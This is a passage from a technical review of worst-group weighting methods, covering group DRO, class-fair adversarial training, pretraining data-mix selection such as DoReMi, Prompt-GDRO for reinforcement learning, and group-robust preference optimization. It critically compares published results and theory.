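plus two smaller terms that shrink like m/T and 1/n, up to logarithms. The guarantee is for an ensemble of models from the run. For ten classes and δ = 0.05, getting the last term down to 0.1 takes about 1,200 models, whereas the experiments used one.

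The first term is a bigger problem. If the model errs on more than a sixth of its draws, 6C/T exceeds 1 and the bound is vacuous. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassifies nearly half of the test images under attack, and a similar error rate in training would make the term about 3.

The theorem also gives a recommended value, η_q = √(ln m/(4mC)). If the model errs on half of 10 million draws, this value is about 0.0001, which is 50 times the one that worked. Pethick and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that the mistake bound doesn't hold for every sequence. So the theorem motivates the algorithm without explaining its results.

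### Ten classes or 50,000 examples?

CFOL adapts focused online learning, a method from *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) that treats each training example as its own group. The earlier method uses the same half-uniform sampling, with a tree structure so that drawing from N examples and updating a weight take about log N operations.

Their theorem also assumes a mistake bound C. After on the order of (C + N log N)/ε rounds, an ensemble of on the order of log N/ε models has an average loss of at most ε on every training example. If ε is just below one half, a majority vote of the models classifies every training example correctly, as in boosting. Training a linear classifier this way takes on the order of N + C rounds, up to logarithmic factors, compared with N × C for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

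In Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler's experiment, a network learned to tell faces from other image crops. Their method fitted all 246,000 or so training examples within 30 passes, while ordinary training still had an error of 0.13% after 14,000 passes. Test error was 0.14% with their method and 0.35% with ordinary training. When so few training errors remain, ordinary training spends nearly all its time on examples the network has already learned. But Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler had first removed every example that another network of the same design got wrong. This guaranteed that a perfect fit existed, and it probably removed many mislabelled crops too.

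Adversarial training is a much harder setting for this method. In 50,000 draws, the uniform half alone gives each of ten classes about 2,500 observations, but each of 50,000 examples gets only one every two passes, by which time the model has changed. The estimated loss of a single example can reach 100,000, compared with 20 for a class. Any model that misclassifies even one image has a largest error of 1, so the maximum over examples barely distinguishes a good model from a bad one. A class error rate averages over thousands of images, so it falls gradually as the model improves.

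### Validation losses as the signal

In *WAT*, Li and Liu (2023) used Hedge with losses from held-out images. They set aside 300 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in each class. After every pass through the rest, they measured each class's loss on the held-out images, updated the weights, and trained on the reweighted training losses. The overall average loss also had a weight, as if it were an eleventh class. At the end, the algorithm picked a checkpoint using the class losses on the held-out images.

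Held-out losses are useful here because adversarially trained networks overfit badly. Late in training, the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises, so the training loss is least informative when the class weights have accumulated most of their history. Martinez Gil and colleagues later used held-out losses for networks that interpolate. Measuring every class once per pass also avoids the noisy division in EXP3.

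The accompanying bound is weak. It concerns each class's lowest validation loss in any round. The largest of these is at most the average weighted validation loss over the run plus ln(m + 1)/(η_q T), if losses lie between 0 and 1 and each class's average loss is sufficiently above its minimum. But different classes may reach their minimum in different rounds. If one model has losses of 0 and 1 on two classes and the next has 1 and 0, both minima are 0, yet each model fails completely on one class. The bound also includes the learner's average weighted loss, which it does not limit.

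The experiments are more persuasive. Li and Liu built on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. These are accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Method | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| Weights and attack sizes adjusted by class (FRL) | 45.9 | 26.1 |
| Cost-sensitive class weights | 40.3 | 29.2 |
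| WAT, η_q = 0.01 | 47.7 | 22.6 |
| WAT, η_q = 0.1 | 46.0 | 30.1 |
| WAT, η_q = 0.5 | 44.0 | 31.1 |

At η_q = 0.1, WAT gained 8.4 points of accuracy on the worst class and lost 2.6 points of average accuracy. It also trained on 6% fewer images and needed an extra evaluation after each pass. Cost-sensitive weights came within a point of WAT on the worst class but lowered average accuracy much more. On CIFAR-100, WAT's smallest lead over another method was one point, or one test image.

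Pethick and colleagues tried fixed weights computed from the class accuracies of a first run, and the worst class did no better than with ordinary training. But those weights differed little between classes. A softmax of negative accuracies gives a class at 23% accuracy only 1.7 times the weight of one at 74%, and averaging the result with uniform weights narrows the gap further. Li and Liu varied the weight of the weakest class by hand and found that 0.15 worked much better than 0.05, while 0.25 lowered both average and worst-class accuracy. A good fixed weight may well exist, but the adaptive update avoids the need to search for it.

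### One protocol for several methods

CFOL and WAT had different starting points, so their published numbers aren't comparable. Zhi and colleagues reran both with the same network and evaluation. The table gives average and worst-class accuracy (%) under AutoAttack. SVHN is a dataset of digits photographed from house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.0 / 18.8 | 47.3 / 31.9 | 33.9 / 5.8 |
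| TRADES | 49.5 / 24.5 | 50.5 / 29.5 | 34.7 / 9.0 |
| CFOL | 43.0 / 22.1 | 37.0 / 27.6 | 23.0 / 6.1 |
| WAT | 46.8 / 30.9 | 47.0 / 33.3 | 29.7 / 11.6 |
| CODAT | 46.6 / 32.3 | 46.3 / 38.6 | 29.5 / 13.3 |

TRADES, which uses no class weights, beat CFOL on the worst class in each of the three datasets. WAT's gain should therefore be measured from TRADES, which makes it 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 instead of 12.1.

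CODAT, Zhi and colleagues' own method, replaces the multiplicative update with a formula. It gives class i the weight

(1/m) × [1 + √c × (L_i − L_avg)/SD],

where L_avg and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the class losses in the current minibatch, and c limits how far the weights can move from equality. As long as no weight comes out negative, the model is then minimizing L_avg + √c × SD. With ten classes and their choice of c = 0.3, no class can get more than about 26% of the weight. Past losses play no part, so the weights can't lock in.

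CODAT had the best worst-class accuracy in every column, but its 1.4-point lead over WAT on CIFAR-10 amounts to 14 test images out of 1,000. Zhi and colleagues also tried 20 values of c but ran CFOL with one setting on every dataset. The 5.3-point lead on SVHN is more convincing.

CFOL did far worse here than in its own paper, and I doubt the weights are the reason. On STL-10, 100 passes are only 500,000 draws, so with η_q = 0.000002, a class the model always got wrong would end with about 2.7 times the weight of one it always got right. Such mild weights are unlikely to lower average accuracy by 11 points, so some other difference in the training setup probably matters.

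Other methods don't rely on class weights. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) penalizes patterns of confusion between classes, and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) adjusts the class probabilities that a student network learns from.

### Long-tailed data

In long-tailed data, a few classes have many images and most have few. Here the weakest classes usually lack examples, which reweighting can't supply. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*, measured worst-class accuracy (%) on both training and test images:

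| Method | ImageNet-LT: training / test | CIFAR-100-LT: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed class-balanced weights | 84.6 / 0 | 80.0 / 0 |
| Balanced softmax | 91.8 / 6 | 90.9 / 5 |
| Best earlier method (LOS) | 93.7 / 10 | 91.2 / 8 |
| Confusion-aware regularizer | 94.2 / 18 | 92.7 / 14 |

Validation losses would show the problem when training losses don't, but the smallest classes can have too few images to measure validation loss reliably. If the largest CIFAR-100 class has 500 images and the imbalance is 100 to 1, the smallest has five, and holding out one of them gives a validation accuracy for that class of either 0% or 100%.

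Zhu and colleagues instead penalize the spectral norm of the confusion matrix, which records how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others. Rare classes count more in this matrix, and a moving average smooths it across minibatches. On ImageNet-LT, overall accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 56.2% for LOS, but accuracy on the common classes fell from 70.8% to 67.0%. The comparison doesn't include group DRO or any other multiplicative update.

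Pethick and colleagues tried CFOL on a version of CIFAR-10 with ten times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. Worst-class robust accuracy rose from 21.4% to only 22.2% with the usual uniform mixing, and to 25.9% when both the starting weights and the mixing followed the class sizes. They chose the checkpoints using the test set, so these accuracies are probably optimistic. For clean images, *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) adapts the class weights by a linear step that depends on whether a class is among the worst, but not on how high its error is. Its worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was the best or comparable to the best.

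The strongest simple alternatives to adaptive weighting adjust the model's scores for class size. Balanced softmax, a form of logit adjustment, adds the logarithm of each class's size to its score during training but not at test time, so the network learns lower raw scores for common classes. Margin methods such as LDAM instead require the network to separate rare classes by a wider gap. But for confidently classified examples, the constant added by balanced softmax acts like a fixed weight on the loss, so its effect can also fade once the network fits the training data perfectly.

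In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a network with balanced softmax, froze its features, and retrained only the final classifier on batches with equal numbers from each class. Average accuracy on the rare classes rose by 5.2 points on CIFAR-100-LT, 6.9 on ImageNet-LT and 9.8 on Places-LT, a set of scene photographs, but overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell. Each comparison started from the same trained network, so better features can't explain the gains. Terven and colleagues recommend using this step as a control before crediting gains on rare classes to a more complicated method, and adaptive class weights should be compared with it too.

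## Does the method help in training language models?

Group weights should keep their effect during pretraining. A language model usually trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so it can't fit the text perfectly, and the weights' effect doesn't fade as it does under interpolation. The text comes from domains such as web pages, code and encyclopedias, and developers have to decide how much of each to include.

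### Choosing the pretraining mix with a small model

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set the mix for a large model by playing the minimax game on a small one:

1. Train a small reference model on a starting mix.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. Each minibatch draws equally from all domains. The loss for the weight update is the average over tokens of max(0, proxy loss − reference loss).
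3. Average the domain weights over the whole run, discard the proxy, and train the large model on text sampled in those proportions.

The excess loss should single out text that the reference model has learned and the proxy hasn't. Xie and colleagues also tried each half alone, favouring either the domains hardest for the proxy or those easiest for the reference model. Neither matched the full method's accuracy. Clipping the excess at zero can give a domain more weight just because the two models' losses differ on individual tokens, even if they are equal on average. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next, the average excess is zero, but clipping raises it to 0.25.

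The step size was η_q = 1, about 90 times the Hedge value for 22 domains, 200,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1. To keep low weights from getting stuck near zero, the algorithm mixes 0.1% of uniform weights into the stored weights after each update. If a domain's excess loss stays 0.1 below the leading domain's, its weight levels off near 0.0005. If the gap then reverses, the domain needs only about 70 updates to catch up. Weights that change this quickly can swing widely, which is a practical reason to average them.

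For convex losses, the averaged weights approach the hardest mixture, the one whose lowest achievable excess loss is highest. But no theorem guarantees that a larger model trained on that mixture will do better on other tasks.

The main test used The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 domains. With 280-million-parameter proxy and reference models, DoReMi raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mix scored 6.5 percentage points higher on average across five tasks than one trained on The Pile's default mix. It reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Finding the mix took 8% as much computation as training the large model. Four of the five tasks were question answering, which probably benefits more from web text than from arXiv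 papers, but perplexity was also lower on all 22 domains.

On a second dataset with eight domains, the mix from the first round of DoReMi did no better than equal shares. Xie and colleagues then used that mix to train another reference model and repeated the procedure. The second mix did about as well as one that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

The proxy models are the more direct test of group DRO. The table gives log-perplexity, the average loss per token, for models of the same size on The Pile:

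| Training | 280M: worst domain / average | 1B: worst domain / average |
|---|---|---|
| Default mix | 2.39 / 2.32 | 1.94 / 1.87 |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.33 / 2.27 | 2.11 / 2.02 |
| DoReMi's averaged mix | 2.19 / 2.13 | 1.92 / 1.83 |

At 1B parameters, the model trained with group DRO did worse than the default model on every domain, including the worst one, which group DRO is meant to improve. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses by the weights works less well than sampling text in proportion to them. Whatever the reason, training on the fixed mix that group DRO produced worked better than the group DRO training itself.

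The mixes also differed a great deal. The mix from the 1B proxy was weighted towards OpenWebText, and the mix from the 280M proxy towards a different web collection. The 8B model's average log-perplexity was 1.53, 1.52, 1.40 and 1.54 with the mixes from the 70M, 150M, 280M and 1B proxies, compared with 1.64 with the default mix. Since such different mixes all did better than the default, the default may have been a weak baseline.

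### What happened in later comparisons

*DoGE* (2023) reports that DoReMi's weights depend on the size of the proxy model. On a seven-domain dataset, DoReMi gave the CommonCrawl web archive a weight of 27% with a 60M proxy and 38% with an 82M proxy. DoGE's multiplicative update instead raises a domain's weight when a gradient step on that domain also lowers the losses on the other domains. Its weights varied less with proxy size, and finding them with the 82M proxy took 6 hours, compared with 39 for DoReMi.

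Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared such methods with equal shares, also called stratified sampling, which costs nothing. They trained 160M models on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a cleaned public dataset, and measured the average test perplexity over domains:

| Method | Extra training runs | Combinations where it beat equal shares | Largest increase in perplexity |
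|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Regression on fixed mixes | 10 | 4 of 6 | 1.6 |
| Skill-It | one per domain | 5 of 6 | 0.6 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | 6.9 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.8 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | none |

DoReMi had worse average perplexity than equal shares only on the three combinations that included computer code from GitHub. DoReMi minimizes a different objective, but average perplexity is closer to what most developers want.

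Chen, Hu and colleagues explain the failures with a simple model of training. Let A_ij be the amount by which a unit of training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. The next loss on domain i is then

L_i − (A_i1 q_1 + … + A_im q_m).

To lower the average loss, the multiplicative update should use the total benefit of each domain:

q_j ← q_j exp(η_q (A_1j + … + A_mj)) / Z.

DoReMi's update has this form if A_jj is the excess loss of domain j and all other entries are zero, so it doesn't account for how training on one domain affects the loss on another. Suppose training on domain 1 lowers both domains' losses by 0.10, while training on domain 2 lowers only its own, by 0.15. Domain 1 is more useful overall (0.20 against 0.15), even if domain 2 has the higher excess loss. Aioli estimates the A_ij during training by briefly favouring one domain at a time and recording how every validation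 loss changes. It consistently improved on equal shares, but by an average of only 0.27 perplexity points.

*GRAPE* (2025) also separates the domains the model trains on from the tasks it should do well. The algorithm weights the tasks according to their progress, and adjusts the weights of the training domains to help the tasks that currently have the most weight.

Online Data Mixing (ODM) skips the proxy and updates the mix during the main run, using a variant of EXP3 with the domains' losses as payoffs. Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* that ODM's published formula differs from its code. The formula multiplies the payoffs by a factor that shrinks to zero, then exponentiates them. The weights therefore end up nearly equal whatever the losses are. When the factor is 0.01, for example, payoffs of 2 and 3 give a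 weight ratio of only 1.01. The code leaves the factor out, and ODM's first author confirmed that the reported experiments had used the code.

Held and colleagues tested both versions of ODM, DoReMi with three different starting mixes, and several simpler rules. They trained models of 550M to 4.1B parameters and measured the loss on correct answers to coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and knowledge questions. The best of the nine existing mixes came from UniMax, a rule that calculates the shares without any training. It makes them as equal as possible without exceeding a set number of passes through any dataset. For example, if a run uses 100 billion tokens from datasets of 400, 20 and 5 billion, with at most one pass through each, the shares are 75%, 20% and 5%.

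UniMax performed best both when text was plentiful and when the run had to repeat some of it. Repetition is difficult for group DRO because its objective doesn't account for how much text each domain has. DoReMi's mix for The Pile raised the share of YouTube subtitles from 0.4% to 5.0%, so a run of the same length would repeat them 12 times as often.

Two studies found more favorable results for DoReMi. In *DataFlex*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reimplemented DoReMi and ODM in one framework. Both methods beat SlimPajama's default proportions on perplexity and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, for a 1.5B model at two training lengths. They also did so for a 3B model, but by less than one point on MMLU. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 Medium model averaged 36.5% on nine tasks with DoReMi and 35.4% with equal shares. Simply weighting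 the training by current losses gave 37.2%, and the paper's own method, DoGraph, gave 37.9%. A single science quiz accounts for over 40% of DoReMi's gain, much as one reading task accounted for most of the gain in the pretraining test with extrapolated weights. On several of the nine tasks, every method scored close to chance.

Developers can also choose a data mix without using the minimax game. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure behind the mixes for Olmo 3, a family of open language models. For m domains, the developers train 3(m + 1) models of 30M parameters on different fixed mixes, so 24 domains require 75 models. They then fit a formula that predicts task losses from the mix, and choose the mix with the best predicted results, subject to a limit on repeated data. Small models seem adequate for this, since models with at least 15M parameters ranked the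 mixes much as 1B models did, with a rank correlation above 0.89. The procedure takes more runs than DoReMi, but it measures how a mix affects the tasks instead of inferring this from excess losses.

### Weighting prompts by the model's success rate

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt. It gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the average for that prompt, divided by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. (The "group" in its name is the set of answers to one prompt, not a group in this report's sense.)

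*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, by Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, adds group weights to GRPO. The method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts prompts into ten bins by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts. A prompt changes bins only when its success rate passes a boundary by some margin. In each round, the algorithm updates a moving average for every bin b,

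S_b ← 0.88 S_b + 0.12 × (the bin's latest mean loss),

and multiplies the advantages of the bin's prompts by exp(0.65 S_b), up to a maximum of 15.

This drives the weights apart much less than Hedge does. If two bins' losses stay 0.6 apart, their multipliers settle at a ratio of about 1.5. Hedge with the same step size would reach that ratio after one round and a ratio of about 9 × 10^16 after 100.

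The moving bins are a problem for the no-regret argument. Even if the weight player ran Hedge and had low regret, the rest of the proof would need L_i to be the same function of θ in every round, but bin 3, for example, contains different prompts each time.

Suppose successive models fail on one prompt 90% of the time and on another 10% of the time, and the two prompts switch places every round. The lowest occupied bin always has a failure rate of 90%, yet a model drawn at random from the run fails on each prompt only half the time. A bin's success rate also doesn't show progress, because a prompt that the model learns to solve moves to another bin, and each bin's success rate stays in the same range by definition. Because prompts move between bins, the algorithm has no fixed worst-group loss to minimize. Panaganti and colleagues treat the bins as fixed within each step and present their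 convergence theorem as an idealization.

A second problem is the loss used to update the weights. A prompt's advantages sum to zero by construction, so if the current model generated the answers, the prompt's GRPO loss is also zero, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the original model. This holds whether one or three of four answers were right. The loss moves away from zero only as the model changes between generating the answers and training on them. In the experiments, the algorithm also divided each bin's loss by the bin's share of the minibatch, so the weights may partly have reflected how rare a bin was.

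That could help explain why, later in training, most of the extra weight was on bins 6 to 8, where the model already succeeded 60% to 90% of the time. A player maximizing the failure rate would have put the weight on bin 0.

The models still improved. Panaganti and colleagues trained three Qwen3-Base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows pass@8, the percentage of test problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts:

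| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4B | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8B | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Prompt-GDRO improves on GRPO by 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. The paper's headline figures of 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% express these gains relative to GRPO's score. Each score is from the run's peak checkpoint, which favours runs that fluctuate more, and the results table doesn't show the spread between seeds. The gains also varied by model and test. The 4B model's average accuracy on Olympiad problems rose from 30.5% to 41.0%, while the 1.7B model's accuracy on the Minerva test stayed at 14.6%.

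Rollout-GDRO changes how many answers the model samples per prompt instead of changing the weights. The number ranges from 2 to 12, with an average of 4. If the noise in a bin's gradient has variance v_b for a single answer, the best number of answers is proportional to √v_b. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, that means 2 and 6 answers. Its gains were about as large as Prompt-GDRO's, even though it doesn't give any bin more weight in the objective.

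Only a smaller study, on the MATH benchmark, measured the worst group directly. In the worst group, the model solved 33.9% of problems on the first attempt with GRPO, 37.7% with class-based group DRO and 39.6% with the smoothed update. Smoothing also raised the effective number of groups from about 12 to 24.

### Keeping the tasks fixed

In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) use tasks as the groups, so the groups don't change during training. The three-task version combines Countdown (arithmetic puzzles), Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (a test of inductive reasoning). They point out that the GRPO loss can be zero both for a task the model always solves and for one it always fails, so their algorithm bases the weights on rewards instead.

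Pure worst-task training still went badly. Almost all the weight went to whichever task was worst, shifted abruptly when another task became the worst, and left Countdown with almost none for most of the run. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the minimax objective and to the exponential form of the weights. Their update may have made it worse, because it takes gradient steps on the logarithms of the weights, which multiplies each task's step by its current weight. A weight of 0.01 therefore changes a hundredth as fast as it would under Hedge with the same step size.

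Their first change is to update the weights using both each task's reward and its recent improvement, so that a task whose reward is low but rising doesn't get most of the weight. The second is a new sampler that keeps the intended task proportions among the prompts that contribute a gradient. A prompt contributes none when all its answers get the same reward. If two tasks have equal weights but this happens for 80% of one task's prompts and 20% of the other's, then without the new sampler the first task supplies only a fifth of the useful prompts.

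With these changes, accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a stronger baseline that discards prompts that produce no gradient and samples replacements. Average accuracy remained competitive. In the three-task setting, the method reached 50% accuracy on the worst task in half as many steps. This is better evidence for worst-group training than the Prompt-GDRO results, because the groups were fixed and the comparison measured accuracy on the worst one. But it supports a softened objective rather than strict minimax training, which collapsed. In fine-tuning on clinical messages, standard group DRO also hurt the smaller models, while the bounded weights of STaR-DRO mostly helped.

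### People who disagree

Developers also train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to a prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they picked. If most of the comparisons come from one group of people, the model mainly learns that group's preferences.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-group objective to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The DPO loss on each comparison is ln(1 + exp(−s)), where s measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The method minimizes the highest average loss of any group.

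Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer A and the other 20% prefer answer B. With s measured in favour of A, the majority's loss is ln(1 + exp(−s)) and the minority's is ln(1 + exp(s)). Ordinary DPO settles at s = ln 4, with a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. The minimax solution is s = 0, where both losses are 0.69 and the model favours neither answer. Worst-group training is more useful when the groups care about different prompts, or when the model can infer the user's group from the prompt.

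The paper also proposes a compromise, which minimizes

(1 − χ) × the average loss + χ × the worst-group loss.

Mixing fixed weights into q gave this kind of objective. In the example, with the average weighted by group size, χ = 0.2 gives losses of 0.45 and 1.02. Any χ of 0.375 or more gives the pure minimax answer, so a setting that looks moderate may not be a compromise.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) instead trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the language model to maximize the lowest expected group reward. It proves an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward model. The example shows why, since a single reward fitted to all the comparisons ranks A above B and so misrepresents the minority. The experiments used GPT-2, with sentiment and conciseness as the competing preferences, and the larger Tulu2-7B.

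The groups' separate rewards may not be comparable, however. Comparisons between two answers determine only the difference between their rewards, so adding 5 to every reward for one group fits its choices equally well but can change which group counts as the worst off. DPO losses don't have this arbitrary constant, but a group whose members often contradict one another still has a higher irreducible loss.

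*MPO* (2025) shows that the max-min approach generalizes the older practice of adding up several rewards with fixed weights. It describes both approaches as limited in practice and instead combines preferences in a post-processing step.

### A worst-case objective or a useful curriculum?

The minimax theory cannot explain some of the successes above. Ordinary training minimizes an average of the group losses. If it finds the best model for its mix, no other model can have a lower loss on every group, because that model would have a lower average too. Group DRO can then help the worst group only at the expense of others. Yet DoReMi's mix lowered perplexity on all 22 domains, and Prompt-GDRO raised average accuracy on every benchmark. The baselines must have fallen short of the best achievable models, and the new weights helped training get further in the same number of steps, as a good curriculum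 does.

A curriculum like this may not need adversarial weighting. DoReMi's fixed mix outperformed the adaptive run that produced it, and UniMax outperformed DoReMi without using any losses. For Prompt-GDRO, one useful control would be a fixed rule that favours prompts with success rates between 60% and 90%. Another would replay the recorded weights in a new run with a different seed. If either did as well as Prompt-GDRO, a simple schedule would be enough, and the minimax game would be a needlessly complicated way to find one.

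The available comparisons can't settle whether the method helps in training language models. DoReMi's largest test used a model with 8B parameters, and later comparisons that included DoReMi used models with at most 4.1B. Prompt-GDRO's gains of five to seven points would be convincing if they held up over several seeds and at a stopping point chosen in advance. For data mixing, many reported differences are around one point, and the choice of baseline often matters more than the choice of algorithm.
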